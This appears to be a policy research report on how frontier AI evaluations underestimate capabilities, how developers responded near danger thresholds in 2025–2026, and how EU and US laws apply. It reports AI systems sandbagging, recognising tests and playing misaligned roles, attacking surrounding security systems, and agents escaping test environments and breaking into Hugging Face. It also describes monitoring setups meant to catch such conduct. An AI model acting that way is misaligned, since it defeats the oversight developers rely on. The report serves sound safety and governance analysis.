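A model may also fail because the test ends before it has finished working. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They raised the token limit for each attempt to between 5 million and 100 million, depending on the benchmark. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the new limit was 5 million, compared with a typical 64,000. When a model's working record grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. The model could also submit many answers to the same question, and in some runs it was told after each one whether it was right.

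Larger budgets substantially improved results in hacking, advanced mathematics, expert knowledge and work at a computer's command line. With large budgets, newer models generally solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A test that keeps the same small budget year after year can therefore underestimate models by a growing margin, making progress look slower than it is.

McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, so their results are a lower bound on what a determined user could get from a model. But telling a model whether its answer was right may make its score too high. That feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for work with pathogens, where a result might take weeks.

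Spending limits can also distort comparisons between models. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of complete hacking tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 11.0% of tasks with a budget of $5 per task and 19.2% with $10. It did worse than other models on small budgets because its tokens cost more, but it could get the best results when the budget was large enough. A group with a few thousand dollars to spend would care about the larger-budget result.

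More computation doesn't always raise a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that an anonymous Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench hacking tasks it failed, but a much larger token budget brought only a negligible improvement. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending raised scores on Cybench but not reliably on a network defense test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the defense test with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used.

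Testers therefore need to measure how the score changes with the budget. *Beyond Success Rate* describes a way to do this without separate runs for each budget. Testers let each run go on for a long time, then calculate what the score would have been if they had stopped it earlier. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not reached the model's limit. A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that it can also result from a cap on the number of turns or from poor handling of long records.

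### Improvements after release

Even a thorough assessment covers only the techniques known at the time. Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, using methods its developer may never have tried. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on artificial records of hacking exercises. Its success rate on a set of hacking challenges rose from 2.0% to 7.7%. Giving the original model a second attempt at each challenge raised its rate only to 3.0%, so testers who relied on extra attempts would have missed most of the gain from training.

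The original score understated what others could get the model to do by a factor of nearly four, and the developer could not have corrected this by running the same test again. The higher success rate, 7.7%, is still low, and a much stronger model might gain proportionally less.

Outsiders have fewer ways to improve a model whose weights are private, but they can still build better scaffolds. In *CyberGym-E2E*, agents that had failed a task got a summary of their attempt and specific feedback before starting over. This raised success rates by five to seven percentage points without any training. Falling prices have a similar effect, because an attacker with a fixed budget can afford longer runs each year.

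Academic papers are a poor guide to a model's current limits. Starace reports that the *Frontier Lag* audit covered 4,766 papers, and that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on a general capability index at the time of its evaluation. If this is Epoch AI's index, the gap is about eight months of progress at the usual rate.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also score low because it isn't trying its best. It may refuse a dangerous question that it could have answered, or deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can largely rule out refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has learned to follow instructions but hasn't learned to refuse them. Sandbagging is harder to rule out because a model that fails on purpose can look the same as one that lacks the ability.

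Recognising a test lowers a model's capability score only if the model also has some reason to do badly, such as having learned in training that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions. Without such a reason, the model may try harder, as a student might in an exam.

Tests of a model's behaviour are more easily distorted than tests of its ability when the model recognises the test, and the distortion doesn't always make the model look better. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gemini models that correctly recognised a scenario as fictional and played along, sometimes by playing a misaligned AI. Such a model could look more dangerous in the test than it would be in real use.

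*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* describes how Anthropic looked for underperformance in the model's dangerous-capability tests. The company randomly selected 1,000 transcripts from tests of the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained snapshots, then had another AI model search them for refusals and sandbagging.

If a model openly reasoned about underperforming in 0.3% of all transcripts, a sample of 1,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. The check is weaker for a problem that appears only in the finished model. If the sample were split evenly among the four versions, the finished model would have to show the problem in about 1.2% of its transcripts for the same chance of catching one.

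The check also depends on what the models write down. Anthropic considered it unlikely that a model would systematically underperform without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. The post's author doubts this will stay true and expects it to fail when it matters most. The assumption seems reasonable for now, because current models write out much of their reasoning, but developers can't tell from the transcripts when it stops being true.

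Comparing checkpoints doesn't require that assumption. Suppose a model solved 40% of a set of virology problems halfway through training and only 25% at the end, while its scores in the rest of biology rose. It may have learned to refuse, lost the knowledge in later training, or begun to underperform. Testing the helpful-only version can help separate refusal from the other explanations. The comparison across checkpoints fails if the model underperforms from an early stage, because there is no higher score to compare with.

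Developers don't always trust their own elicitation. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) used tests of sabotage and related skills to argue that a model had weak deception abilities on complex tasks, but added that Anthropic lacked high confidence in its elicitation of these capabilities. This caveat weakens the argument a good deal, because the testers may have failed to bring out deception abilities the model had.

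### Saturated tests

Good elicitation can't help once a model solves nearly every task in the test. The table below assumes that each doubling of a model's time horizon triples its odds of solving a task, and that each assessment uses 100 fresh tasks. The last column compares the rise in score with the standard error of the difference between two assessments.

| Doublings since the model solved half the tasks | Expected score | Rise from the previous row | Rise in standard errors |
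|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | |
| 1 | 75% | 25 points | 3.8 |
| 2 | 90% | 15 points | 2.8 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 1.8 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 2.4 points | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.8 points | 0.6 |

The first doubling is easy to see in the score, but the fifth can't be distinguished from random error. The test's useful range may end even sooner, because some tasks have wrong answer keys or broken software, so no model can pass them. A score of 99% still shows that the model has passed a warning threshold set at 60%, but the company can't tell from it whether the model is one doubling short of the critical threshold or has already passed it.

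METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, explains that most of the company's tests of autonomy were saturated. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

People who work with a model every day know things about it that a test can't measure, such as how often they have to correct it. But 16 people is a small sample. If one in ten of a company's researchers had found a way to hand over a junior colleague's whole job to the model, a random group of 16 would still have a 19% chance of including none of them. The staff are also judging their own employer's model.

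By August, with its best tests still saturated, Anthropic also judged Claude's ability by the pace of the company's own research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said Claude had made this research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This measure has no upper limit, but like Google's data on its own pace of research, it shows a speedup only after it has happened.

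Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they take a long time to make. Someone has to invent tasks that would occupy an expert for weeks, check that they are possible, and find people to attempt them for comparison. If a company waits until its tests are saturated before commissioning new ones, it will have no useful measurement in the meantime. It could instead start when its best model solves about 75% of the tasks, since the table suggests that two more doublings will use up most of the test's remaining range.

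### Correcting a low reading

The most direct correction is to put more work into elicitation, but even specialists have limited time for it. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and did less for the others. Elicitation can also take a lot of computation. McFadyen and colleagues allowed five attempts at each of 71 hacking challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so testing a single model could have used up to 17.75 billion tokens. A company can afford this for a full assessment, but probably not for every weekly screening test.

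It can, however, use the full assessment to estimate how far the screening tests fall short. If a model has a time horizon of 6 hours in the standard test and 12 hours with the best elicitation, the gap is one doubling. The company can add this gap, *e*, to its safety buffer:

*B = g(D + L) + zs + e*.

With the numbers from the worked example, a gap of one doubling raises the buffer from 2.24 to 3.24 doublings and lowers the warning threshold from 8.5 hours to 4.2. The company should measure the gap again at each full assessment, because the gap differs between models and may be growing. It should also enlarge the buffer to allow for improvements that outsiders might find before the next assessment. Nobody can measure those in advance, but the gains in earlier models after release are a reasonable starting point for an estimate.

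A company can also train a copy of its model on the dangerous task, as *Cyber-Zero* did with hacking. This can reveal abilities that prompts miss, including ones the model is holding back. Developers of open models need such a test in any case, but it may overstate the danger of a closed model, since the training can teach the model something that customers could never get from it.

Real use can expose errors that all of a company's tests share, because users don't follow the testers' habits. In a month of ordinary work, staff may find that a model can do something it failed at in every test. But this evidence comes late, and sometimes only through an accident, as when OpenAI realised it had underestimated its model after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

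### Elicitation and test recognition in the Gemini 4 Argon report

Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon treats elicitation as part of the assessment's basic method, and discusses it both for the assessment as a whole and separately for hacking and harmful manipulation. This makes sense because the two abilities need different help. A hacking agent needs suitable tools, long runs and a way to tell whether an attack has worked. A model in a manipulation test needs instructions that make it try to persuade, and enough conversation with a person to have an effect.

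The assessment of biological and similar weapons discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance just before its conclusion. That is a good place to discuss them, because a conclusion that a model is too weak to help someone make a weapon depends on the model having tried during testing.

Google also had independent testers examine the model in all three areas of misuse. Outside testers choose their own prompts and tools, so they are less likely to repeat the company's mistakes. They can still make some of the same mistakes, especially if they have only a few days with the model or receive the same version and settings as the company's testers.

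Google has set a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness in its general framework. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. A model without these abilities would find it hard to underperform consistently without anyone noticing. Once a model has them, a low score in biology or hacking is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

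## What has happened when a model neared or reached a threshold?

Between spring 2025 and late 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had to act on evidence that a model was near a dangerous level of ability. Google issued two alerts in 2025 while it still judged its models below the critical threshold. In most of the later cases, the developer announced that it could no longer rule out that its model had reached the threshold.

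| Model | Threshold in question | Stage at which the developer noticed | Earlier notice | Timing of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Early warning, cyberattacks | Around release, exact date not public | None public | Before the critical threshold |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Critical, biological and similar weapons | Before release | Forecast three months earlier | Forecast before, finding with it |
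| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Early warning, biological and similar weapons | By release | None public | Before the critical threshold |
| Astra, August 2026 | Critical, cyberattacks | During development | Six months at the level below | With the critical threshold |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Critical, biological weapons and cyberattacks | By its limited release | Alerts for earlier models in 2025 | Alerts before, finding with it |
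| Unnamed Anthropic model, November 2026 | None named | Before release and full internal use | Not public | Not public |

### Google's alerts for Gemini 2.5

In spring 2025, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, which Google defined at the time as enough help to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. In August it reported a second alert, for biological and similar weapons, when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that uses more computation on each answer.

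Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and disclosed the cyber alert only afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether the company knew of the alert at the time. That uncertainty matters less for an early warning than it would for a critical threshold, because the model was still below the level at which Google thought stronger safeguards were necessary.

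The cyber alert seems to have come early enough. In November 2025 Google still placed the newer Gemini 3 Pro below the critical level, so it had at least six months to prepare, while the company in the worked example needed four months to respond to a test result. But Google has not published its own response time, so it is unclear whether six months was enough for the safeguards it had in mind.

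An alert threshold also gives only one useful warning. Gemini 3 Pro was above it too, but that alone couldn't show whether the critical level was one month away or twelve. After the first alert, Google needed another way to measure how close its models were to the critical level.

### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 under those safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to give people with a basic technical education significant help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

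The evidence included a trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Based on its threat models, Anthropic estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but each average had a margin of 13 points. If the internet-only group's true average had been 20%, for example, the ratio would have been 3.15.

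Anthropic concluded that it couldn't clearly rule out the danger, though it had done so for every earlier model. It added classifiers that check conversations for help with such weapons, and it strengthened protection of the model's weights, including by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with a ratio of 1.7, stayed under the older safeguards.

This was the best-timed response of the six, because Anthropic had announced in advance that it would probably need the safeguards and had them working the day it released the model to the public. The public record doesn't show how well it protected the weights in the weeks before release. Anthropic had been building many of the security measures for some time, so the date it declared them active is weak evidence of how secure the weights were before then.

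### Astra

OpenAI has no separate early warning threshold, but its "High" level, which has its own safeguards, also works as a warning that "Critical" may be next. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach High for cyberattacks (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*). GPT-5 had scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If each doubling of a model's time horizon triples its odds of solving a task, as in the earlier example, that is a gain of about two doublings in three months. Part of the gain may reflect the newer model's specialisation in programming, but OpenAI still had good reason to expect little time between levels.

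OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. On 6 August, after a few days of testing Astra, it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. The flaws must include every level of severity.
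- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

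Experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it is a judgement whether one browser, one operating system and a set of V8 flaws count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation.

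OpenAI's two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part, although news reports often connected the pause with the Astra finding of 6 August. In response to that finding, OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, including isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the weights. It also arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

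The new monitoring covers training and evaluation that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI extended it to all other uses of Astra with tools. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems, which review the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says the monitoring adds roughly 20% more computation, though this varies a lot between tasks.

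OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when the new requirements were in place. Four days later it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, though at first it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. That judgement came less than four weeks after the finding, compared with four months in the worked example. OpenAI probably managed this because it had been improving its cyber safeguards with each launch since February and repairing its research systems since July, and a company starting from nothing would need much longer.

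The safeguards had improved but still had gaps. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would still get at least one answer from Astra 59% of the time, compared with more than 99% for Sol. The additional filters and account checks exist partly for this reason.

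OpenAI also gave Sol and Astra extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks, with opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI turned off its hacking safeguards for these tests, so the difference comes from the models. But OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, and a model could have held back because it recognised that it was being tested.

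*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) asked whether OpenAI had caught the danger in time, pointing out that its agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. The warning came in time for the public, since no customer had access to Astra, but late for OpenAI's own research. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, but on 7 August some of the work with Astra didn't meet the new standard, and on 18 August a significant number of tasks were still on hold. Nobody outside the company knows how long Astra had been above the threshold when the tests began.

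The 2025 edition of the framework didn't specify which safeguards a Critical model would need, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until OpenAI had specified them. The six months at High should have been enough time to prepare. The High rating would have been a proper early warning if the framework had required OpenAI to design and build the Critical safeguards once a model reached High for cyberattacks.

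The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. If the newspaper was right, the company reorganised its assessors weeks before they had to judge its most dangerous model to date.

### OpenAI's framework after Astra

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment and reflect the abilities of future models. Constantin described this as a rewrite of rules, mostly from 2023, that no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

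The summer's events show that the framework needs to change. It ties safeguards mainly to a model's capability level, and at High it focuses on deployment. The agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, using a model whose capabilities OpenAI had underestimated. Rules based on what a model can access, such as tools and networks, would have applied to that evaluation despite the wrong estimate.

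OpenAI has since changed its practice faster than its framework. In late September, it was still working on a document to codify the new rules for training. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company monitored all internal uses that involve tools. In August, the broadest rule had applied only to Astra. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new edition of the framework by early December. Until it does, outsiders have to compare its conduct with several blog posts rather than a single set of commitments.

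### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, Google announced it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In October, the company said it could not rule out that Argon had reached Google's critical levels for biological weapons and for cyberattacks.

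Google first gave the model to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they can use it without the usual guardrails. Google says Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use, which shows why defenders would want it early. But with the guardrails off, protection against misuse depends on Google's choice of partners, monitoring, and how well those partners guard their accounts.

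Google's results for Argon differed between fields. In a separate assessment of the model's effect on AI research, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. For biological weapons, Google tested Argon against both the critical level and the lower Tracked Capability Level, but for cyberattacks the report contains only an assessment against the critical level.

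If the Gemini 2.5 alerts count as notice, Google had about 17 months to prepare for the cyberattack risk and 14 for the biological weapons risk. That is more time than any company in this field has said it needs to build safeguards, yet Google chose not to open Argon to the public immediately. Its safeguards may not have been strong enough for this model, or Google may have wanted to give defenders a head start regardless. The alerts may also be a poor measure of how much notice Google had, because it revised its framework in between, and a critical level from 2026 may not match one from 2025.

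It is also unclear when Google first suspected that Argon might be at a critical level. If the first sign came from the full assessment before release, the weights may have existed for months with less protection than Google would have wanted. If it came from a checkpoint during training, Google may have had time to improve security before training ended.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay in releasing the company's latest model. He said the classifiers against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also limited its own staff's use of the model while it strengthened monitoring, because it was concerned that the model might take unauthorised actions such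 as hacking. Amodei said the delay could be extended if progress wasn't satisfactory by January.

Amodei did not name a capability threshold. Of the two indicators that Campos and colleagues propose, the warning came from the one for controls, because the safeguards fell short of the level that the model's abilities required. A company can find such a shortfall without knowing exactly how capable its model is. But the announcement doesn't show when Anthropic learned that the model would need better classifiers, so outsiders can't tell whether an earlier warning failed or the company had one and built the safeguards too slowly.

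Anthropic restricted its own staff as well as customers, which avoided part of the problem with delaying only the public release. It will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones. This resembles the fixed waiting period before internal use discussed earlier, but it applies only to training.

### Precaution or too small a buffer?

Anthropic in 2025, and OpenAI and Google in 2026, went from saying that a model was below the threshold to saying that they could not rule out that it had reached it. This is a sound way to decide on safeguards, because a company that waits for proof that its model can help build a weapon will have a dangerous model without adequate protection in the meantime. The Astra case supports this precaution, since further tests confirmed the suspicion within four weeks.

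The same finding comes too late to serve as an early warning, because the company needs the safeguards immediately. In the worked example, the critical threshold is 40 hours and the standard error is 0.3 doublings, so the company can rule out danger with 95% confidence only if a model scores below about 28 hours. Its warning threshold is 1.75 doublings lower, at 8.5 hours. That gap equals seven months of progress, which covers the time between assessments and the time needed to respond. A less accurate test would lower both figures but leave them 1.75 doublings apart.

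A company with a large enough buffer should therefore expect to reach the point where it can't rule out danger, and should have its safeguards ready by then. Anthropic had them ready for Claude Opus 4, at least for public use. OpenAI didn't have them ready for Astra, since it had to stop work that lacked the necessary protection. It's unclear whether Google had them ready for Argon, because the model's limited release has more than one possible explanation.

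A finding can come late even if the company chose its buffer carefully. Capability may have jumped, or progress may have become faster than any reasonable forecast. But eight months before the Astra finding, OpenAI had publicly said that its models' cyber abilities were accelerating. After that, a buffer based on the old pace would have been hard to justify.

Precaution also becomes less informative if it never ends. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it explained that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, newer models are available. If every new model might have crossed a threshold, that threshold can't help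 a company distinguish between them. The company then has to use the next higher threshold, which needs a test that can give a clear answer.

Unnecessary precautions also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. A company can remove such safeguards later if the model turns out to be harmless. The damage from a stolen or misused model is harder to undo, which favours caution, but the inconvenience to users is a good reason to keep testing after a precautionary finding.

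### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Several companies have changed a threshold, or the safeguards attached to it, when their models were close to it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research used to be the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. By February 2026, Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this came mainly from the staff survey described earlier. Under its newer policy, the company instead considers whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

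There is a good argument for the change. A company can automate a junior job without much effect on the world, while a doubled pace of progress would leave everyone less time to prepare for dangerous models. The old threshold also depended on what counts as a whole job. But Anthropic replaced the old threshold when it was becoming very hard to show that its models were below it, and the new one is probably harder to reach. The new threshold also gives less warning, because the company can confirm a doubled pace only after progress has sped up. A company could keep the old threshold as an early warning for the new one.

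Anthropic may already be close to the new threshold. In August it estimated its own speed-up at less than double, but METR's November estimate was about double. METR used a different comparison period and different measures, so its estimate doesn't establish that Anthropic has reached the threshold. But it does make that hard to rule out, only nine months after Anthropic moved away from an earlier threshold that was also hard to rule out.

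Companies can also change the safeguards a threshold requires without changing the threshold. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard no longer covered theft by insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights. Such insiders are very difficult to stop, and Anthropic could reasonably prefer a standard it could meet. The researcher ryan_greenblatt criticised the change as quietly weakening the requirements. The timing supports this criticism, because the same amendment a year earlier would have looked much less like an adjustment to fit a launch date.

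In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, arguing that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new edition as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and strengthening the requirements for reducing them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found the argument for removing persuasion unconvincing. The original Critical level had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and thezvi argued that OpenAI was still responsible even if society also needed to respond. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new edition connected tests and safeguards more sensibly, but worried about the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks. The critic also considered the framework a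 weak commitment because it didn't state how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

Google's rules let it move an alert threshold that a model has already reached, in case it first set the threshold too low. This is less serious than moving a critical threshold, but Google would be making the decision when accepting the warning would cost it money. In the worked example, raising the alert from 8.5 to 12 hours is half a doubling, which would shorten the notice by two months.

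Making threshold revisions easy to check is more useful than banning them, because a ban would leave companies with thresholds they know to be wrong. A developer could publish the new threshold before testing the next model, explain the evidence for the change, and report the model's results against both thresholds. If the model is above the old threshold but below the new one, readers would know that the revision decided the outcome. The developer could also estimate how many months of notice the change adds or removes, and show that its safeguards can still be ready in time.

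## What do laws and outside evaluators add?

Publishing every change to a threshold helps only if someone outside the company can check the change and find out when the company tested its models. European and Californian law now requires developers to report on their models at certain times. Since March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let independent evaluators work inside their offices, where they can see what happens between reports.

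### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice explaining how companies can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool, but a company that doesn't sign it still has to obey the Act.

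The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on severe risks. Signatories promise to assess each model throughout its life. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points that can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, how much computation the model uses to answer, or which tools it has. Each company chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework.

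The Code is firmer about full assessments. A company must complete one before it puts a model on the EU market, and another when its reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold. More post-training, new tools, a near miss or a better testing method can each be grounds for a new assessment. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the assessment before customers get the changed version. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated report based on a full assessment at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment.

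Some of the Code's rules have a similar purpose to early warning thresholds, though the Code doesn't use that term. For biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, a company has to define at least one capability tier that its model hasn't reached. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. If it can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it has to take measures before it proceeds.

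The company also has to include a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, test results that are too low, and safeguards that fail. The buffer formula includes the first two as *g(D + L)* and *e*. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't give a size. However, the company must describe its margin in the model report, which the AI Office normally receives unredacted, so officials can compare the margin with the current pace of progress.

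The Code also gives testers more time than they are used to. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, including those by outsiders. METR had between 6 and 12 days with the OpenAI models mentioned earlier.

The Code's main weakness on timing is that a company doesn't have to submit a model report until it puts the model on the market. The company has to assess risks during development, but it can use the model internally for months before the AI Office receives a report.

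### State laws in the United States

California's law, SB 53, focuses more on internal use (full text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable dangers that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

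Such a developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, and how it reviews those assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

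Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it proposes, the developer also has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. This requirement would cover a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face, even if no customer ever used it. But the law doesn't set a deadline for the assessments themselves, so a company that assessed nothing in a quarter might have nothing to send. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't check how recent the tests behind them are.

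Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow, so a company could have several near misses without having to report any of them. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

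Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 18 hours, so the fine alone is unlikely to make a large developer delay a model, though a public lawsuit might.

SB 53 does not require audits. An earlier version would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois has a stricter rule, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). An annual audit can show that a company skipped a test it had promised, but probably too late to serve as a warning.

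New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to a new state office every three months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules as well as enforce the law. The department may be able to clarify deadlines without a new statute.

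The European Commission's enforcement powers started a year after the duties they enforce. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists recalls, access to models and requests for information among these powers. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Main deadlines | In force? | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Code applies it | Full assessment before release, after important changes, and at least every six months for the most capable models | Yes, with enforcement since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission |
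| California SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments by release, yearly framework review, internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Yes | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Internal-use summaries every three months | From 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services |

### What the companies' frameworks promise

SB 53 and the Code both rely on frameworks that the companies write themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, defends this arrangement on the grounds that regulating early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have a way to check their claims. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules.

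How well this works depends on whether the frameworks contain promises that anyone can check. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI graded twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria, many based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

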